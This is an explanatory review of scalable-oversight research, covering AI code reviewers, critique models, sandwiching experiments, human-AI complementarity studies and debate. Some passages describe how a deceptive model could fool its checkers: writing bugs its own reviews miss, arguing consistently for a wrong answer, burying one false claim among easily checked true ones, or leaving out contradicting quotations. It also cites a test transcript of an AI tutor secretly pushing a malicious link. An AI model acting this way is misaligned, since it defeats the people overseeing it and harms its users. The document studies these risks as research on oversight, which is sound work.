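Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in the article *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, acknowledge that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. Its successor can read a whole project and run the code. It is meant to favour comments for which the following quantity is as large as possible:

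P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A judge who receives a critique still has to spend effort checking it. Developers stop using a reviewer whose comments take too long to check, so OpenAI accepted that its new AI reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms.

By October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This is only a rough guide to how often the comments are right, since a developer may follow a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. Trębacz says that some developers have begun to treat a review with no complaints as proof that code is safe, but such a review gives them nothing to check.

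The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so it might learn to write bugs that its own reviews miss. Developers revised the code after 46% of review comments on changes written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviews still work, but they cannot directly measure whether the model has learned to write such bugs.

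Critique models have improved quickly since then. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs that people had found in open-source projects and asked AI reviewers to examine the changes that introduced them. In its top five comments, the best model in February 2026 identified 47.7% of the bugs, and the best model in July identified 71.9%. The July model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those that people had discovered only later.

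Results were up to 25.5% worse on one company's private code, where more of the bugs could not be recognised from the change alone. Here the AI reviewer, too, lacks knowledge of the project, which a developer working on it might be able to supply. Misleading descriptions or comments in the code also fooled some AI reviewers, so a dishonest author might deceive the critique model as well as the judge. Yang and colleagues used no human judges and could count only bugs that somebody had eventually noticed.

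### Finding a flaw and weighing it

FindTheFlaws is a collection of solutions in which Recchia and colleagues had experts mark the errors. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. The programming set has 648 competition problems. About half have a working solution, and the rest have a solution with a subtle bug that GPT-4 inserted. The researchers kept a bug only if tests confirmed it and GPT-4 then failed to detect it.

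Two programmers assessed each solution and read a GPT-4 argument for the correct verdict. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments, even though all reached the right conclusion. A judge persuaded by a flawed argument would be scored as correct but might believe something false about the code. For the science set, experts revised wrong solutions so that they might fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The non-expert would therefore face both an unfamiliar subject and a solution written to mislead. When Recchia's team tested the leading models of early 2025 on the collection, experts still outperformed them on some tasks.

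In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) applied the planted-bug method to research plans, which can't be tested quickly. They took experiments from published machine learning papers and had a language model edit each one to introduce a single methodological flaw, such as letting a method see data from the test set. The typical edit changed 2% of a proposal of about 1,050 words. Models then had to pick the sounder version in both reading orders, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5, one of the two best models, succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. When it scored each proposal separately, which is closer to ordinary reviewing, it ranked the original higher 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

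The models often named the planted flaw and then chose the flawed proposal anyway, because they dismissed the flaw as standard practice or took extra detail as a sign of rigour. The critique can therefore be better than the verdict, whereas in OpenAI's summary study, models' estimates of quality contained information that their critiques left out. McAleese and colleagues found a similar advantage for critiques of code. They trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, and in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critique models still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A person who reads the critique and ignores the model's verdict might therefore do better than the model, if they can tell which of the listed flaws matters.

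Ebadian and colleagues did not test whether people can do this. They had people with graduate training in machine learning check the pairs, but these checkers knew that one version was altered and saw the differences highlighted. The checks suggest that about 86% of the pairs have a real and consequential flaw. Among the reviewed pairs that three leading models all got wrong, only 66% did. For most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the experiment, but not that the change clearly made the experiment worse. Some saw it as a reasonable trade-off, so part of what looks like model error on the hardest pairs may be disagreement about what makes an experiment good.

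## Non-experts questioning an unreliable model

A critique model's comments on an output may leave out something the judge needs to know, but a judge with a chat assistant can ask for it. In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people questioning a model that was often wrong answered about three quarters of a set of hard questions correctly, well above what they or the model managed alone. On one of the two tests, they could have scored nearly as well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. On the other, some of them probably checked what the model told them.

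### Cotra's proposal

The idea of sandwiching comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a blog post about how to practise supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. She started with GPT-3, a language model trained on a lot of medical text. It could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote what a random internet user might write. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had succeeded.

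Cotra suggested having experts train a model to do a task well. People less capable than the model would then try to match that result without the experts. For example, people who can't program would supervise a model that writes short programs, or people who know only English would supervise translations into French with nothing but a dictionary. They might use other models to explain technical terms, split the problem among many people, or get the model to explain its work in simpler language. Replying to a reader, she agreed that this second stage should use neither the experts nor their data.

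Cotra's examples all involve people who are unfamiliar with the subject. Another reader suggested that researchers could instead use people who can do the task but give them too little time or withhold some of the facts. This is much easier than finding a task that only specialists can do, but people who are short of time can recognise a right answer once someone points them to it, which people who don't understand the subject often can't do.

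The proposal mostly avoids value gaps. One reader pointed out that people rarely disagree about how to judge medical advice, so success there would not show how to handle questions on which people do disagree. Another reader worried that the model would learn to produce work that looked good to its supervisors without being good, and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. She was also very uncertain whether her projects would help with a model that behaves well only during training, and she called this a weakness of the proposal.

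Cotra hoped that sandwiching would eventually also help people evaluate models that surpass the best experts. She saw no particular reason why a method that worked for groups at several skill levels would stop working at that point. But a method that relies on what participants already know will work less well as the questions move further beyond their knowledge.

### One test of knowledge and one of time

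Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, is drawn mostly from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. Participants had no time limit, but many questions needed specialist knowledge, which created an unfamiliarity gap. The second was QuALITY, where the five-minute limit created an effort gap.

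The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. It received the QuALITY story automatically, but not the question or the answer options, so participants decided what to ask. They could reset the conversation, because the model tended not to contradict its earlier mistakes. The instructions for QuALITY told participants not to read the story from start to finish, and warned that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

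Five people took each test. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. After each question they saw the correct answer, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first half of the questions and the second.

In each group, one person did far better alone than the other four, scoring 84% on MMLU or 89% on QuALITY. The researchers left both out of the results because they also beat the model, and sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that the MMLU participant was unusually good at trivia and the QuALITY participant at speed-reading. The speed-reader's score is good evidence that the other QuALITY participants lacked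 time, because someone who could read the story in five minutes came close to the 93.5% that Pang and colleagues had found for readers with no time limit.

### What the participants gained

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
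| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four participants, alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four participants, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individual participants closed about 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the expert estimate on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. Both expert estimates are rough. The MMLU figure is the question compilers' guess at how a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY figure is from a majority vote. Because both figures describe groups, a fairer comparison uses the participants' combined votes, which gave more weight to confident answers. By that measure, the model's help closed 50% of the gap on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY, so it helped much more when participants lacked time (QuALITY) than when they lacked knowledge (MMLU).

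The voting results also hint at how people used the model. On MMLU, participants working alone gained 8.8 points by voting, presumably because they knew different things. With the model they gained only 2.6. Voting can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, and people who take their answers from the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. On QuALITY, voting added 1.4 points for participants alone and 9.2 for participants with the model. Those using the model must have been making different mistakes, which would be surprising if they had all simply accepted its answers. However, the model may have given them different answers, since each person asked their own questions.

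Access to the model made people more confident as well as more accurate. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy of 75.4%. In the 84 cases where the vote reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, the answer was right only 81% of the time, so a supervisor who acted only on those answers would still have been wrong almost one time in five. On QuALITY, the most confident answers were right 88% of the time.

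### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A participant could beat both the model and their own unaided score without checking any of the model's answers, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the others. Neither Bowman and colleagues nor later critics of the experiment calculated how well this would work, but the accuracies in the table are enough for a rough estimate.

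Suppose people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess at random among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then:

k + (1 − k)/4

On MMLU this was 57.2%, so k is about 0.43. Now suppose the model answers a share m of the questions correctly, and people defer to it whenever they don't know the answer. Their accuracy becomes:

k + (1 − k)m

For MMLU this is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%, close to the 75.4% the participants scored. For QuALITY, k is about 0.31 and the same calculation gives 72%, nearly 5 points below their score of 76.8%.

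The calculation assumes that people know which questions they can answer, so they never defer on a question they could have answered or insist on a wrong answer. This seems reasonable for MMLU, where participants' unaided confidence matched their accuracy fairly well. It is more doubtful for QuALITY, where they were right 49% of the time but expected to be right only 38%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning the model is just as accurate on questions people can't answer as on questions they can. If the model is less accurate on the questions people can't answer, deference alone would produce a lower score, and participants must have done more than defer to reach 75.4%.

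The near-perfect match on MMLU is partly luck, because four people's scores are not that precise. The remaining 5 points on QuALITY are uncertain for the same reason. Bowman and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on the full set of questions but the participants' accuracy on a sample of 100. The model could easily have been 5 points more accurate on that sample, which would raise the estimate for deference from 72% to over 75%.

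Participants may also have improved the answers they deferred to by questioning the model well. When the researchers had the model reason step by step 20 times and used a second model to pick the best attempt, it scored 66.9% on QuALITY. Deferring to answers of that quality would give about 77%, enough to account for the participants' entire score. Participants had no second model and only five minutes, so the answers they got were probably not quite as good. On MMLU, however, they found that asking the model for its steps helped. Skill at prompting a model is useful, but it is different from the ability to tell when the model is wrong.

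### Longer conversations and wrong answers

Bowman and colleagues thought their participants had done more than defer to the model. Participants reported trusting the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. If this kind of cross-examination produced the gain, one might expect people who did more of it to get more answers right.

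In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found the opposite on MMLU. Participants had sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.60 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with a 7% reduction in the odds of a correct answer. The difference was larger when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model, with an average of 3.61 messages for correct answers and 5.80 for wrong ones, and a 15% reduction in the odds per message. In both sets of transcripts, people who reset the conversation at least once were less likely to be right. In the original experiment, accuracy was highest when people asked the model nothing.

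Recchia and colleagues conclude that the strategy "answer if you know, otherwise defer" may explain some of the gain on MMLU. People who know an answer don't need a conversation with the model, which would account for the high accuracy of answers given without any messages. In the 2025 first version of the paper, they put more weight on participants knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

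The transcripts can't show that long conversations did harm, because hard questions probably led people both to send more messages and to get more wrong. Someone who sent eight messages and failed might also have failed with two. To find out whether questioning helps, researchers would have to vary how many messages people may send, for instance by allowing some of them only one. A false positive rate would also help, but Bowman and colleagues do not give one. It would be hard to define in their experiment, because a model questioned in several ways may have given several different answers.

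One of the published MMLU transcripts shows a participant mixing checking with deference. The question asked what kind of restriction a deed creates in property law when it allows only single-family houses on lots of at least two acres. The participant asked the model to define a negative covenant, then an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and then asked which of these would cover a limit on lot size. They also asked what an easement was, then reset the conversation and gave the model the whole question. Both times, the model's answer was "negative covenant", which was correct.

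This questioning is more careful than asking once and accepting the answer, and it could have exposed a model that was guessing. But someone who knows no property law cannot tell whether the definitions are right, so they have deferred to the model on the definitions instead of on the answer. A model that was consistently wrong about covenants would have passed every one of these tests.

### Checking against the story

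On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. Participants in the original experiment sent an average of 4.53 messages on questions they got right and 4.54 on questions they got wrong, and the repeat with a stronger model showed no significant difference either. Recchia's team argue that answering from what they knew would have helped participants little, because nobody could read the story in time. This slightly overstates the case. Participants working alone scored 48.6%, about twice what guessing would give, so they learned something useful from five minutes of skimming.

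The more important difference is that QuALITY participants could check the model's answers against the story. Several of them used the model mainly to find relevant passages. One described asking a question and requesting a quotation that contained the answer. The participant could then search the story for the quotation, confirm that the model hadn't made it up, and read the lines around it. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that people could search for.

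A quotation reduces half an hour's reading to a few sentences, much as the highlighted passages in OpenAI's summary experiment saved judges from searching for the relevant text. This works because participants understood the story once they were looking at the right part of it. On MMLU, the model could also have quoted a textbook, but participants had no textbook to check the quotation against.

The method has limits even on stories. Participants found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent things or rely on very weak evidence. A single quotation can't settle these questions. A true quotation can also mislead if a later passage reverses its meaning, though this model had no incentive to look for such quotations, unlike an adviser trying to defend a wrong answer.

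### The limits Bowman and colleagues named

Bowman and colleagues did not think that their method would be good enough for supervising more capable models, and they gave six reasons.

1. The experiment was a simplified form of sandwiching, with unambiguous multiple-choice questions and no attempt to retrain the model on what participants got out of it.
2. Participants saw the correct answers as they went along. Real supervisors have to decide without that feedback whether their method is reliable enough to use.
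3. Participants got only what the model would tell them when asked. It may have held useful knowledge that would take other incentives, or a study of its internal workings, to bring out.
4. Leaving out the two best participants made it harder to notice people whom the model doesn't help.
5. People sometimes gave wrong answers with great confidence, after accepting plausible claims that they had little ability to check.
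6. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect practised this task. Supervision will matter most on tasks that are less like a model's training.

The second and fifth problems make each other worse. A participant who accepted a false claim about property law learned from the answer key a moment later that the answer was wrong, and could then trust the model less on the next legal question. Without the key, nothing would have corrected the participant's trust.

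Nobody was trying to mislead the participants. The list does not mention this, although elsewhere in the paper the researchers recommend testing debate partly because it gives a model a reason to argue for wrong answers. The closest the model came to acting adversarially was a side effect of being trained to be helpful. It sometimes went along with participants' misunderstandings, and one participant complained of its "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me". Asking for plain true-or-false answers seemed to reduce this.

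### What people can add to a better model

If people answer what they know and defer on the rest, their advantage over the model alone is k + (1 − k)m − m, which simplifies to:

k(1 − m)

With k at 0.43 and the model right 57% of the time, the advantage is about 18 points, which is what Bowman and colleagues observed on MMLU. If the model improves and the people stay the same, the advantage falls to about 11 points when the model is right 75% of the time, 4 points at 90% and 2 points at 95%.

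Even a perfect checker's advantage would shrink as the model improved, because such a checker can add only 1 − m. Under these assumptions, people correct the same 43% of the model's errors however good it gets. But they correct only errors on questions they could have answered without the model, and they accept its answer to every other question. If people start using the better model for harder questions, k falls too. On a question that no expert can answer directly, k is zero, and this kind of supervision adds nothing.

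The formula also treats k as fixed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) criticises methods for dividing work between people and AI on similar grounds, because people's competence changes with practice and the help they receive. A model could raise k by teaching its users some property law, if what it teaches is true.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a larger study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), suggests that both assumptions behind the formula are optimistic. They gave questions from nine sources, including QuALITY, to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They set aside one source because the model scored 98.3% on it, leaving people almost nothing to add. On the other eight, the model scored 68.9% and the majority vote of the people who answered each question scored 49.9%.

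The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. The published accuracies imply that this would have happened on about 12% if the two had made their errors independently within each source. People tended to get the same questions wrong as the model, as one would expect if some questions are hard for both. They therefore had less to contribute than the formula predicts.

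They also didn't reliably know when to contribute it. Someone who always knew whether to trust the human's answer or the model's could have gained all 8.9 points. Xu and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the two answers based on how confident the human and the model were. The best rule gained 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have found more of the model's errors on the science questions.

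Real teams can do worse than the model alone, which the formula rules out, because people sometimes overrule a correct answer with a wrong one. *Confirmation bias* cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together typically led to losses when the AI was the better of the two and to gains when the people were. On MMLU, Bowman's participants and their model happened to be equally good, so people had plenty of the model's errors to correct and no strong reason to trust it over themselves.

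Xu and colleagues also tested help that resembles a short chat. For 122 questions on which the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first answer they saw, even when the second was right.

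## Checking a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* also describes two experiments by Recchia and colleagues in which judges knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them, which is the score a judge would get by always accepting its answers. On average, judges did not beat that score in either experiment, even when they had about 20 minutes per question and could search the web.

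Both experiments used questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Most participants would know little about these subjects, so they could not beat the model just by using knowledge it lacked, as some of Bowman's participants may have done.

### Questioning the model

For the first experiment, the team recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one per subject. Participants first guessed the answer and estimated how likely they were to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. The instructions taught them methods that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking separately whether each answer was true or false.

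Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time, and their final answers 71% of the time. The conversations clearly helped, but participants were still less accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning, but the bonus made no detectable difference.

The published counts show that participants introduced more errors than they corrected. Each person had one question that the model answered wrongly when asked directly, for a total of 192. Participants got 72 of these right, or 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they got about 82% of the remaining questions right, which means they gave wrong answers to about 103 questions that the model had answered correctly. Their false positive rate was about 62%, although this is approximate because the model sometimes changed its answer during a conversation.

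Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model had got wrong, the group that read both arguments did significantly better. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. It makes sense, though, because someone who sees only the model's answer may never see the case for the other one.

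Participants who had not read the arguments did better on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. They tended to defer to the model with high confidence, which works well when the model is usually right but would have lowered their score with a less accurate model.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first experiment had no outside sources and may not have tried very hard. For the second, the team hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. Participants read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. They were not allowed to use other AI tools.

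Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word. GPT-4's argument was that one word meant crying and the other screaming, and the first step on its list was to look up both words. This was good advice, but experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

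Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Among the first 67 participants, the list seemed to make performance slightly worse. The team then offered the remaining 39 participants $15 for each correct answer and let them take longer than 20 minutes, and the difference between the groups disappeared. But participants without the list scored 74% both before and after these changes, so there is little sign that the extra money made them better at checking.

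Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they averaged 73%. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The team did not assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few to show that GPT-4 held the others back. But the main participants' initial guesses were close to chance, so twenty minutes of research seems to have helped almost as much as GPT-4's answer.

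A rough calculation helps explain why people who had both did no better than people who had either one. Suppose research leads to the right answer 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two would agree on about 61% of the questions, and the answers they agreed on would be right 89% of the time. When they disagreed, GPT-4 would be right only about 53% of the time, so a judge who could not tell which to believe would end up at about 75% overall. To do better, the judge would have to recognise when a source really settles the question.

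This limits how much the effort gap can explain. More time and outside sources helped people who started out knowing almost nothing, but did not make them better than the model. The web gave participants access to legal and medical knowledge, but not the training to weigh it, so part of the unfamiliarity gap remained. Even more time might still have helped, because the team did not compare time limits and few of the people who were allowed to take longer did so.

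### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. It makes sense to become more confident in an answer when a usually reliable model supports it, but researching a wrong answer should on average lower that confidence again. Instead, participants became even more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research. The research had some value, since their confidence in its correct answers rose more. But confidence in wrong answers also rose after research among participants who earned a bonus for each correct answer.

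Two biases could explain this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, whatever the source of the belief. Both make people accept too many wrong answers, but automation bias mainly explains why someone would check a machine too little. Confirmation bias also explains why checking could make matters worse, and Recchia and colleagues think it occurred here.

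A wrong answer often contains many true statements. Suppose the doctor checks the model's recommendation of a blood thinner by confirming that the patient is 78 and has an irregular heartbeat, and that cardiologists often prescribe the drug for this condition. Each confirmed detail makes the recommendation seem more reliable, but none concerns the kidney test result that makes the dose wrong. An extra hour would help her if she spent it looking for reasons to reject the dose, rather than confirming more details that would only make her more certain.

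The experiment does not prove that bias was the cause. A person with no legal training could find the right rule, read it with an open mind and still misunderstand it. Web pages may also be especially misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A better test would randomly assign some people to research the question before seeing the model's answer, then compare the groups on the questions it got wrong.

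Hiding the answer might not be enough, because judges can often guess what a model would say. For example, a judge asked whether a model is trustworthy knows the model will probably say it is. Recchia's team call this an implicit consultancy effect. They also caution, in the 2026 version of *Confirmation bias*, that their results apply only to the simple kinds of help they tested and show little about scalable oversight in general.

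### Showing evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried showing people what an AI had found without showing them its conclusion. People judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. Ratings from a more careful group of people served as the answer key.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that gave that verdict. They could then keep the AI's confident verdicts and have people rate the other sentences.

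| How the 1,918 sentences were rated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people, unassisted | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unassisted people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people voting where its confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, but people also saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the vote of unassisted people. People could therefore improve on an AI that was much better than they were overall, because its low confidence showed where they were needed. Jain's team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

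The researchers also compared nine forms of AI help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. Showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only form that significantly improved their overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a change that could be due to chance.

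Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out. The verdict mostly made people agree with the AI more often, which helps only if one already knows the AI is right.

The team also showed people two full explanations, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Unlike in Recchia's first experiment, seeing both sides did not help when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues note that this version had twice as much text as any other, so people may have stopped reading it.

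The evidence display seems to have helped mainly by saving people a search. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, individual accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Practice may also account for part of the 91.3% in the table, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In the later round, combining the AI with practised but unassisted raters gave 90.3%. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep adapting AI help as the people using it improve.

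### Which tasks gained from human help

Jain's study covered only fact-checking. Its follow-up, by Xu and colleagues, looked for similar gains on a wider range of tasks and found very few. The overall gain over GPT-5-mini alone was 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952. Three were questions people could answer by searching the web, and one was a graduate-level science question. There was no gain on stories, reasoning puzzles, very hard academic questions, or transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user.

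On the web questions, people had an advantage when a single search was enough. All 12 questions that they got right and the model got wrong were of this kind, such as one asking for the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The model did better when a question required several linked facts.

The team also had the model split each question into smaller tasks. The model answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to people, and combined the results into a final answer. The table shows results for the questions on which the model had been least confident. People's answers are majority votes, and the last row combines three sets of transcripts.

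| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Split into tasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Possibly deceptive AI assistants | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

There were few questions, but the successes and failures make sense. Splitting helped when a question could be divided into facts to look up one at a time. On the stories, the model did almost all of the tasks itself, so the improvement came from the model, and the result only matched the model working alone. The science questions often required a person to consider several technical facts together, and the model was sometimes confident in wrong intermediate answers.

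A more basic problem was that the model could leave out the question that mattered. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the transcript into ten questions about subjects such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People had done better without this help because they had at least considered that question.

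On the full set of transcripts of this kind, unassisted people scored 83.3%, slightly above the model's 81.7%. They tended to notice social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation to obtain someone's email address, while the model was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. Combining the two should have helped, but Jain's method uses the model's confidence to decide when to ask a person, and on these transcripts the confidence was no guide to when to ask.

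*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, describes a larger test with 416 people and 3,957 questions, including whether plans for robots were safe and whether a model was lying. Majority votes of three unassisted people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The people and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

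The researchers then showed people three possible answers from Sonnet with short reasons. They put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not just choose the answer with the highest confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but on the questions that Sonnet had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With help from Gemini, which split questions into smaller tasks, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People's accuracy at recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

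An average can therefore stay the same or improve while people become less useful as a check on the model. The size of the effect is uncertain because the assisted and unassisted conditions were separate studies with no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assisting models also couldn't search the web, which probably explains some of a 26-point fall on web questions with Sonnet's help.

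The experiment on court cases went better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* found that people followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and that the correct recommendations helped more than the wrong ones hurt. Unassisted people did worse than the AI on every requirement, but assisted people did better than the AI alone on most of them. These participants saw the AI's verdicts, so hiding the verdict is not always necessary. They also had citations to check, and it is probably easier to judge whether a document in the case file meets a requirement than whether a stranger's explanation of surgery is right.

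### Honest mistakes and consistent lies

These results show how well people catch unintentional errors, because none of the models advising them was trying to deceive them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes gave wrong answers by mistake, and when a model argued for a false answer, people also saw an argument for the true one. Researchers had instructed the assistants in some of Xu's transcripts to deceive their users, but not the model that helped people evaluate the transcripts.

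Some of the methods that worked depended on the model's errors being unintentional. Recchia's team read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or did both. Most of the rest were due to luck or to mistakes such as clicking the wrong option.

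A model that is unsure of an answer often contradicts itself when someone asks the question in different ways, but a deceptive model that has the right answer can argue for a wrong one consistently. If a model has overlooked the kidney test, it may respond that the dose is too high when the doctor asks about the patient's kidneys. A deceptive model could reply that the test is out of date and repeat this in every new conversation, so asking more questions would make its answers seem more consistent.

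When Recchia's team had GPT-3.5 imitate how the most successful questioner in their first experiment asked questions, its accuracy on 72 new questions rose from 75% to 84.9%. The conversations were long and led the model to reconsider its first answer. That helps when a model can find the right answer with more thought, but it may not help when a deceptive model has already found it.

Outside sources are a better safeguard, since the model doesn't control what they contain. But if people become more confident whenever they confirm part of an answer, a deceptive model could include many true claims that are easy to check and put a false one where few people would look. Quotations have a similar weakness. Jain's system guaranteed that each quotation came from the cited web page, but the AI chose which ones to show. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people did no worse with this evidence, perhaps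 because some quotations contradicted the verdict. A deceptive model would leave those quotations out.

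## Debates about a text the judge has not read

When an adviser leaves out a quotation that would expose an error, the judge may never learn that it exists. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same material can supply it. Researchers have tested this idea mostly with the stories from QuALITY, giving debaters the whole text and judges limited access or none. Debate did not help judges who could skim the story, but it clearly helped those who could not see it at all, with human debaters in 2023 and with language models in 2024.

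### Judges who could skim the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because they are harder to defend.

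The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between a right and a wrong answer. On some questions they saw only the story. On others they also saw the quotations both writers had picked, with or without the arguments. Clicking a quotation took them to its place in the story.

The quotations improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Parrish's team reports accuracy for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Across the groups, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with the story and quotations, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with the arguments as well.

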